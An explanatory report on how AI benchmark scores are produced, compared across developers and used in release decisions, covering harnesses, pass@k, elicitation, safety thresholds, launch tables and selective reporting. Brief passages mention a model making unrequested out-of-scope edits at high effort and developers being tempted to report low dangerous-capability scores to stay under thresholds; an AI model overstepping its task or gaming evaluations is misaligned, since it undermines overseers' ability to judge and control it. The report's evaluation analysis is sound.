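# Comparing AI capability benchmark scores across developers and using them in release decisions

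## What a capability score is and where release decisions use it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring what an AI model can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many benchmarks on each new model and publish the results, usually as percentages, next to those of older models and competitors' models. Benchmarking is older than chatbots. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, and ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

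For most of that history, a research group with a bad score lost some prestige or funding. Today benchmark scores also inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its earlier endorsement of a popular coding benchmark and said that benchmark flaws matter because "these results inform OpenAI's deployment and safety decisions".

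### From one task to a percentage

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it became a standard metric in the releases of leading models. OpenAI has since stopped using it, but it is still the easiest benchmark for seeing how a score is produced.

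Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each item in that benchmark gives the model a copy of a project's code and a description of a problem with it. The model has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code that fixes the problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an invented example of a problem of about that size, in which a login system lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

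A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file. During a test, the software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, does that. If the task is to fix a bug in login code, for example, the harness sends the model a description of the bug and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to read the code, and the harness opens the file and sends back the contents. The model then requests an edit and a test run, reads the error messages and tries something else, which can continue for hundreds of steps. The harness also determines how much of a long session the model can still see, whether a failed call is retried, and when time is up. Anthropic writes that anyone evaluating an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together", so the score measures the combination rather than the model alone.

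When the attempt ends, a grader scores it. For coding tasks, the grader is normally a program that runs tests on the patched code. The attempt passes only if the tests that failed because of the bug now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. In the login example, one test would submit an empty password and check that the system rejects it. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks the logout button gets a zero. Where no program can check the answer, a second language model often grades it, so the score also depends on that model's judgement.

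Models vary from run to run, so a single attempt per item gives a rather noisy score. A careful tester runs every item several times, calculates each item's pass rate, and averages those rates. The result is pass@1, the share of items that the model solves on a single attempt. For example, a model that is run four times on each of 500 items and passes 1,600 of the 2,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 80%.

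Two different models can both score 80% on a 500-task benchmark. One solves the same 400 tasks every time and never solves the remaining 100, while the other solves each task four times out of five. The difference appears only with a looser rule, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. At k = 4, the first model still scores 80%, while the second scores 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

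Real results lie between these extremes. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, a benchmark in which models work out a program's logic without its source code. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and the attempts independent, its score within four attempts would have been about 96%, so there must be many tasks that it almost never solves, even with repeated attempts. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the four-attempt figure, since an attacker can usually try again. A pass@1 from one developer and a pass@4 from another are different measurements, even if both are reported simply as percentages.

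The score also depends on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by better prompts, more tools, a larger computing budget or further training. Of everything that goes into the score, elicitation is the hardest to see from outside. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a body that brings together nine countries and the European Union, treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which testers change a setting, record what happens, and keep the items for the final score separate from the items they tuned on. Testers who do too little elicitation underestimate the model, but they can also do too much and fit the set-up to the quirks of the practice items. The goal need not be the model's maximum performance. A company that wants to know how a product will behave for ordinary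 customers needs a different amount of elicitation from one that wants to know the worst a determined attacker could do with it.

### Where the scores appear

Most readers see scores in a launch table, the table a developer publishes with a new model. The one in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has columns for six models from three developers. Many cells, mostly in the competitors' columns, contain only a dash. Footnotes describe changed prompts and modified tests. According to a line under the tables, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings for how long the model reasons.

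A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety findings at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Coding and science benchmarks are one part; the rest covers topics such as help with weapons, computer break-ins, resistance to manipulation, and whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

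A developer's response to these findings depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before release. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires more safeguards or bars release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

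Frameworks generally define thresholds by describing what a model could do in the world, so someone has to argue whether a score shows that a model has reached one. Benchmarks are attractive because they are quick. OpenAI says it built a suite of automated tests because models are being updated more frequently, and it combines these tests with slower "deep dives" by experts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot serve every purpose.

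### Three uses of a score in a release decision

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example because OpenAI used scores in three ways within about a month, and each use requires scores to be comparable in a different way.

In early August, internal tests of OpenAI's unfinished model, Astra, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that, based on these results and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. A score used to decide which model most needs deeper testing only has to rank the models correctly. Whether the new model is ahead by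 five points or thirty hardly matters at this stage. A false alarm takes up some weeks of expert time, but if the score fails to flag a model that needs a closer look, nobody may examine it.

A release decision can also compare a new model with one already on the market. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and placed it at High, one level below Critical, so a natural question was how much more Astra could do. Answering it requires measuring the size of the gap, with both models tested on the same items and with the same scoring, tools and budget, or at least with deliberately chosen budgets. Errors that affect both models equally then cancel out. But errors in AI testing often affect the two models unequally, since a prompt or a set of tools may suit one far better than the other.

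Comparing two models' scores can cancel out measurement errors that affect both, but comparing one model's score with a fixed capability threshold can't. A score of 70% therefore has to represent the same ability today as it did when someone decided that 70% was worrying. If the testers have since doubled the time limit or replaced some hard items with easier ones, a model can cross the threshold without being more capable than its predecessor.

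Astra's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, show how much these demands can differ. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination (a model's exposure to benchmark items or their answers during training), so it built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that version, OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still ranked higher, and its lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. But Astra's score fell by 61 points, so a fixed pass mark of, say, 50% would have led to opposite verdicts on it.

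OpenAI considered more than whether Astra reached a passing score. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI concluded from all of this evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold.

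### Developer A and developer B

Comparisons between developers are even harder because no single team controls both tests. They can still matter for release decisions. For example, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Suppose developer A reports a score of 80% for its new model on a coding benchmark of 500 tasks, and developer B reports 76% for its own model on the same benchmark. The scores are invented, but SWE-bench Verified does have 500 tasks. A's model has apparently solved 400 tasks and B's 380. Some questions have to be settled before anyone can say that A's model is more capable.

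1. Did both models face the same 500 tasks? Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because of infrastructure problems. If A did the same, its 80% stands for 382 solved tasks. Should the missing 23 all have been failures, A would have 76.4% on the full set, two tasks ahead of B.
2. Which model did each developer test? Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and the version for general use has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A model that refuses a task does not solve it.
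3. Is each figure a pass@1, and over how many runs? Or is it the best of several settings?
4. What harness, tools and computing budget did each model have? On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports, a change of harness alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic found 6 points between the most and the least generous hardware set-up on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. A leads B by 4.
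5. Who measured B's 76%? If the number comes from A's launch table, A may have run the test, or may have copied the figure from B. Anthropic generally takes competitors' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards.
6. What did A and B measure and not publish?
7. Could a difference of 20 tasks be luck?
8. Had either model seen the tasks or their solutions in training, and do the tests accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones?
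9. Has anyone else run both models in one set-up? The Center for AI Safety does this on a related benchmark; in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* every model gets the same harness, whatever its developer prefers.
10. Does the benchmark stand for the ability that matters to the decision? In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are practically level on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, at 74.1% and 73.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, also a coding benchmark, they have 57.9% and 19.1%.

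How many of these questions need an answer depends on what the comparison is for. An official choosing which models go to expert testing can probably send both A's and B's without answering most of them. More of them matter if B argues that its model needs no stronger safeguards than A's, which is already on the market, because B's model scored four points lower. That argument holds only if the four-point difference is real and reflects the dangerous capability rather than skill at fixing login pages.

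## Finding out how each score was produced

A launch table rarely has room for everything a reader needs to interpret its numbers. The next places to look are the footnotes, the system card or a separate methodology page, and the benchmark's own leaderboard and release notes. For example, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports results but links to another page for the methods. It helps to look for the same few facts about every score, because any one of them can matter more than the gap between two models.

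### What to look for

**Version, tasks and scoring.** Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists that model at 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI's launch table lists the same model at 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version with 66 tasks, many of them from science and advanced engineering. Anyone who omits the version number could report either figure as the model's Terminal-Bench score.

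A developer may also have run only some of the tasks, or changed them. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program did badly on the tests. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it ran 1,000 of the 17,900 files and showed its result beside OpenAI's score on all 17,900. Anthropic has found that scores on the smaller set are within 0.01 of scores on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the BenchCAD comparison is probably fine. But a score on the corrected CritPt problems isn't comparable with a score on the originals.

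The same run can also produce two scores. OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, each with several checkpoints. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% if only fully completed tasks count. Anthropic publishes both scores, while the chart on Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page uses the stricter rule. When a language model does the grading, scores also depend on which model is used. The paper on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, found that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Anthropic had to use a different grader because the original, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available.

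**Model and effort.** TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* points out that Meta's best scores for Muse Spark 1.3 come from a "max" effort setting that the company was still holding back for safety testing, so customers could not use the setting that produced those scores. More effort also doesn't always raise a score. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that edits files outside the scope of the task, and Fable 5.1 does best on it at medium effort because it makes more small, unrequested changes at higher settings. A model's score at maximum effort can therefore differ from its best score at any effort, which is what OpenAI reports.

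**Safeguards and fallbacks.** Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos scores 60.9%. Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. On OSWorld 2.0, Fable received a zero whenever its safeguards were triggered. On most other benchmarks, an older Claude model took over the task, so Fable's score includes some of that model's results.

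Vals AI, an outside testing company, ran into this with the earlier Claude Fable 5 and published two sets of results, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% (second place) when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures.

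Scores with safeguards on help people choose a product, because they show what the service does, including its refusals. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous mostly wants scores with safeguards off, since an attacker may find a way around them. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards when it tested GPT-6 Astra on turning software flaws into attacks. Comparing one model with safeguards to another without them can mislead. In Anthropic's results for Toolathlon, a test of tool use, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with safeguards, while Opus 5 scored 80.6% without them. The safeguards affected 15 of Fable's 324 runs, or 4.6%, which is enough in principle to account for the whole 2.8-point gap.

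Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score steadier without biasing it up or down, but reporting the best of several runs raises it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reports pass@1 unless it specifies otherwise and averages several trials on smaller benchmarks. Scores also depend on how broken runs are counted. Toolathlon's public leaderboard counts a run as a failure if the harness produced nothing, so Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 are about three points higher than the leaderboard's.

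The record for each score should include the name and version of the harness, because changing the harness alone can move a coding score by more than ten points. It should also include who ran the test, because a single row of a launch table can mix results from the developer, a competitor and the benchmark's maintainers.

### The launch tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the first days of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares their benchmark tables. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. From these scores, Meta appears to lead and Anthropic appears to be well behind.

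The four numbers come from different runs. Anthropic averaged five runs of Fable 5.1. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), citing Meta's methodology page, reports that Meta ran its own model at maximum effort in the mini-swe-agent harness and took the other models' scores from the company Datacurve's public leaderboard. That leaderboard uses mini-swe-agent for every model, so Meta's comparison is better than most. But Muse Spark 1.3 was not on the leaderboard on September 4, and Meta gave no margin of error for its 1.4-point lead over the top models there. Astra's 74.1% is OpenAI's best result at any effort setting, and the 67.4% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's own figure.

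The three highest scores are within 1.7 points of each other, so the tables don't establish an order among them. Fable's low score is a little odd, because Datacurve's leaderboard has Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74% and Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on several other coding benchmarks. The set-up may be part of the reason. Anthropic attributes the low score to DeepSWE's hidden tests, which it says reject some valid solutions.

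Comparing the scores that several developers report for the same model is a useful check, because the model's ability is the same in each report. The table below compares scores from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page with those reported elsewhere for the same models. The OSWorld scores include partial credit.

| Model and benchmark | Meta's figure | Other figure | Source of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
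| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 68.3% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld 2.0 | 62.7% | 65.7% | OpenAI |
| Opus 5, AutomationBench | 50.3% | 26.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 46.7% | 19.6% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, GDPval-AA v2 | 1824 points | 1824 points | Anthropic |

Anthropic's system card probably explains the first row. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a set of OSWorld tasks that the benchmark's creators released in August 2026, with further corrections, and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. Meta's 68.3% may well come from an earlier release, though Meta doesn't name one in its table. Marie reports that Google's methodology page gives Anthropic's announcement as the source of the 75.4%. Comparing that score with Gemini's is fair only if Google also ran Gemini on the August tasks.

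AutomationBench tests whether a model can carry out business workflows, such as updating customer records across several apps. Anthropic's figures for two models come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta's figures for the same models are roughly twice as high. The most likely reason seems to be a different set of tasks, but a different harness, budget or scoring rule could also contribute.

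Combining scores from different developers' tables can put models in the wrong order. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 49.6% on AutomationBench in Meta's table, and Fable 5.1 scores 31.4% in Anthropic's. But Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Opus 5 is behind Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's. If those rankings hold across both versions of the test, Fable 5.1 is better than Muse Spark 1.3 despite its lower score.

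### When a competitor's published score is good enough

The GDPval-AA figures agree because this test of professional work has a single independent tester, Artificial Analysis, whose results anyone can copy. Marie argues that copying a score can be better than rerunning a competitor's model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned set-up, as long as the developer names the source and the test conditions are the same.

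Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 results show how to check the second condition. In its own runs, Anthropic got 52.3% for Opus 5, compared with 51.8% on the public leaderboard, and 42.0% for Fable 5, compared with 44.5%. The two set-ups agree fairly well on these two models, so Anthropic can reasonably put the leaderboard's 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same row. The check isn't perfect, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's harness and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's, but the 15-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 leaves a lot of room for error.

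OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra then repeats all four of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench figures, as Marie noticed, and adds Google's 19.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A score can thus be copied from a leaderboard into one launch table and then another, and its footnotes become easier to lose with each copy.

Copying also makes it easy to treat competitors worse than one's own model. The new model may get the latest harness, the highest effort setting and weeks of tuning, while competitors get whatever number was already public. Developers have rules that limit this. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that, for its first Muse Spark model, the company used either the competitor's own score or Meta's rerun, whichever was more favourable to the competitor. Google uses competitors' results at maximum reasoning if it can find them, and otherwise the best available. These rules rule out picking a low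 number for a competitor, but they also mean that two scores in the same row can come from different set-ups.

### How settings changed on SWE-bench Verified

Even one developer's scores on one benchmark may not be comparable over time. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool as well as tools for running commands and editing files. For Claude 4, Anthropic used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept that setup through Claude Opus 4.5, whose score is an average of 5 runs. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it went back to 5 runs, at maximum reasoning effort.

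OpenAI used a 477-task subset of the benchmark from o3-mini onwards, until it stopped using the benchmark. For o3-mini, it averaged 4 runs. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set of tasks.

Changing the number of runs affects only how steady a score is, but turning reasoning on can raise the score. Some of the apparent progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could therefore come from turning reasoning on. By June 2026, a table compiled by R&D World (2026) listed a SWE-bench Verified score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

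The effect of missing tasks is easier to bound. If developer A, like OpenAI, ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, its 382 successes give it 80.1% on those tasks and at least 76.4% on the full benchmark. If its model had solved all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored 405/500, or 81.0%. The 4.6-point range between these full-benchmark scores depends only on how many tasks are missing. If the developer had run 489 tasks, the range would be 2.2 points.

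Developer B scored 76%, so A's true lead is between 0.4 and 5.0 points and could be much smaller than the four points shown in the launch tables.

Neither extreme is likely. If A's model solved the missing tasks at the same rate as the others, it would solve about 18 of them and its score would stay at 80.1%. But the missing tasks may not be typical, since tasks that are awkward to run may also be harder to solve. If B published a list of the tasks its model solved, anyone could calculate B's score on A's 477 tasks and compare the two models on the same tasks. Without the list, readers can conclude from B's 380 successes only that its score on those 477 tasks is between 74.8% and 79.7%.

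### How much developers document

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often the public record contains enough information for this kind of check. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and built software that recognises different names for the same model or test and traces each score to a particular set of tasks and a scoring rule. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller set, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

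The software then checks for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, that means the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For agents, which work through a task in many steps, it also means the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were always missing. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

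Much of this data comes from leaderboards and converted files, so it may be missing settings that a developer reports only in a PDF. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, for instance, gives the effort level and number of runs for most of its tests. The 96.5% figure probably overstates how much developers leave undisclosed, but it fairly reflects what someone working from public databases will find.

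Reuel and colleagues also built a comparability signal. When two or more reports cover the same model, benchmark and scoring rule, the software flags scores that differ by more than 5% and lists any settings that differ. It can seldom make this comparison, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results from more than one organisation. Across all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so 51.9% is not the chance that any two published scores disagree. The 5% limit is also the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance, so two careful runs of one model on a small benchmark can trigger a flag.

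*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks much more closely at three developers' reports on dangerous-capability tests. It compares how they describe the chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard. STREAM covers, among other things, which model version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, how many runs there were and how human experts did. Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, and the companies could object before the ratings were final.

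OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, while Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. None of the three reports fully described elicitation or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions about the model. All three were published before STREAM, so the developers weren't breaking a standard they had agreed to. Reuel and colleagues consider STREAM and Audit Cards, another proposed reporting format, partial solutions because neither provides a common data format for the test runs themselves.

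Reed and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can make a safety comparison misleading. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than o1, which was already on the market. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned in the report that the easier version might no longer separate the two models.

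Comparisons between models and people can go wrong in the same way. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro to make Google's results easier to interpret. They note that the experts took the harder version of the virology test, while Gemini took the easier one.

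## Looking for results that were left out

A launch table can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the developer chooses which benchmarks to show and which run or version of the model supplies each score. Sometimes the developer also designs the benchmark. These choices can mislead even when made in good faith. For example, a team that tries several prompts and reports the score from the one that worked best biases the comparison slightly in its own favor, perhaps without noticing.

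### Which benchmarks appear

Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. If each developer publishes only the ten that its own model won, both launch tables will show the developer's own model winning every benchmark listed.

Real tables are rarely that one-sided, but they have gaps. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, examined the 14-row table that Anthropic published with that model in November. Fable 5.2 loses in two rows, once to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and once to Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, so Anthropic didn't leave out every result that its model lost. But seven rows have a dash instead of a score for Gemini 4 Carbon or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A dash can mean that the competitor never published a score, that its model would not run in the same set-up, or that nobody tried, and readers can't tell which.

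Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, measured how much developers overlap in the benchmarks they highlight. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The launch announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of just one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in just one release. The published distribution implies that only 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more developers. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, was in fewer than half of the announcements.

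If only one developer reports a benchmark, its scores can show progress over that developer's older models but not a lead over other developers. Readers can therefore compare two developers only on the few benchmarks both report, and some of the most widely shared, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, are too easy to separate the best models. Developers also describe the same benchmark differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

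The 63.2% is not a rate of cherry-picking, though, because more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025 and other developers had little time to adopt them. Closed models also overlap more, with 23.7% of benchmarks appearing in only one release, compared with 39.3% among models with downloadable weights. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, because the dataset leaves out system cards, where developers usually put those results. The system card is therefore the first place to look for a score that seems to be missing.

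*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested statistically for selective reporting and found no significant effect. It put models on a common ability scale and compared their estimated ability on nine benchmarks that developers seemed to optimise for with their estimated ability on ten others. If developers were inflating scores on the first group, models should look better there. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss an advantage of a few points, but the result counts against the idea that published scores mostly reflect inflation rather than ability.

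### Which run or version supplies the score

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true ability of 76%, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 2 points. Any one variant has about a 1 in 15 chance of scoring 79% or more, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the ten does. On average, the best of the ten scores 79.1%, which is 3.1 points above its true ability.

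For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gain is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on how many tries there were. That number is 0.56 for two tries, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

| Number of tries | Expected gain if scores vary by 1.5 points | Expected gain if scores vary by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
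| 50 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Five tries already give three quarters of the gain from ten, so a developer doesn't need a huge testing programme to benefit.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports similar variation in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even when the models' word choice was as predictable as possible, and a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. If developer A's 80% is the best of ten such runs and developer B's 76% is an average, selection could account for about three of the four points between them.

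The same thing happens with prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looks at embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the scores developers reported were above the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper points out that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development.

For dangerous capabilities, developers can be tempted to leave out high scores, because a low score helps keep a model below a capability threshold. Reporting only the worst of ten runs lowers the score as much as reporting only the best raises it.

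### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model converts the votes into ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, while a 10-point lead corresponds to just over 51%.

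Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team found that some developers could enter many unreleased variants under false names, see the ratings, and publish only the one they liked. By the team's count, between January and March 2025 Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27 private variants, Google tested 10, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

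It is unclear how much this raises a rating, because the paper gives conflicting figures for its simulation. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. They can't both be right for the same simulation, because more variants should give a larger gain. The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

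LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year. It objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped.

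Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the ranges do overlap. A 17-point gap between identical models is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the ratings are faulty. But a developer can exploit such chance gaps if it can discard the lower rating. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would be expected to score about 20 points too high. More votes per variant would shrink that excess, so LMArena's 11 points is plausible for well-tested models, and the simulated 100 points seems far too high for luck alone.

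New votes remove the luck but leave real differences between variants. LMArena considers that a benefit because its tests help developers find their best model. It is less of a benefit to a competitor that tested only one variant, or to readers who saw the rating on launch day, before the new votes arrived.

New votes also help only if people vote on the model the public gets. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Using two versions in one column is less of a problem if the developer labels them. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 labels the cybersecurity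 and biology scores as coming from Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, but a reader who overlooks the label could still credit the public product with those scores.

In May 2025, the operator, LMArena (2025), introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label was to stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had dropped the ten-variant threshold. Any rating with votes from before the model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a rating listed during an early public release must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if this proves false.

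Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and capping private tests, for example at three variants at a time. But a later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Arena may have commercial reasons to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

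### Benchmarks that developers design themselves

Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to evaluate its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Slightly more than half of the 36 came out in 2025, so the practice seems to be growing.

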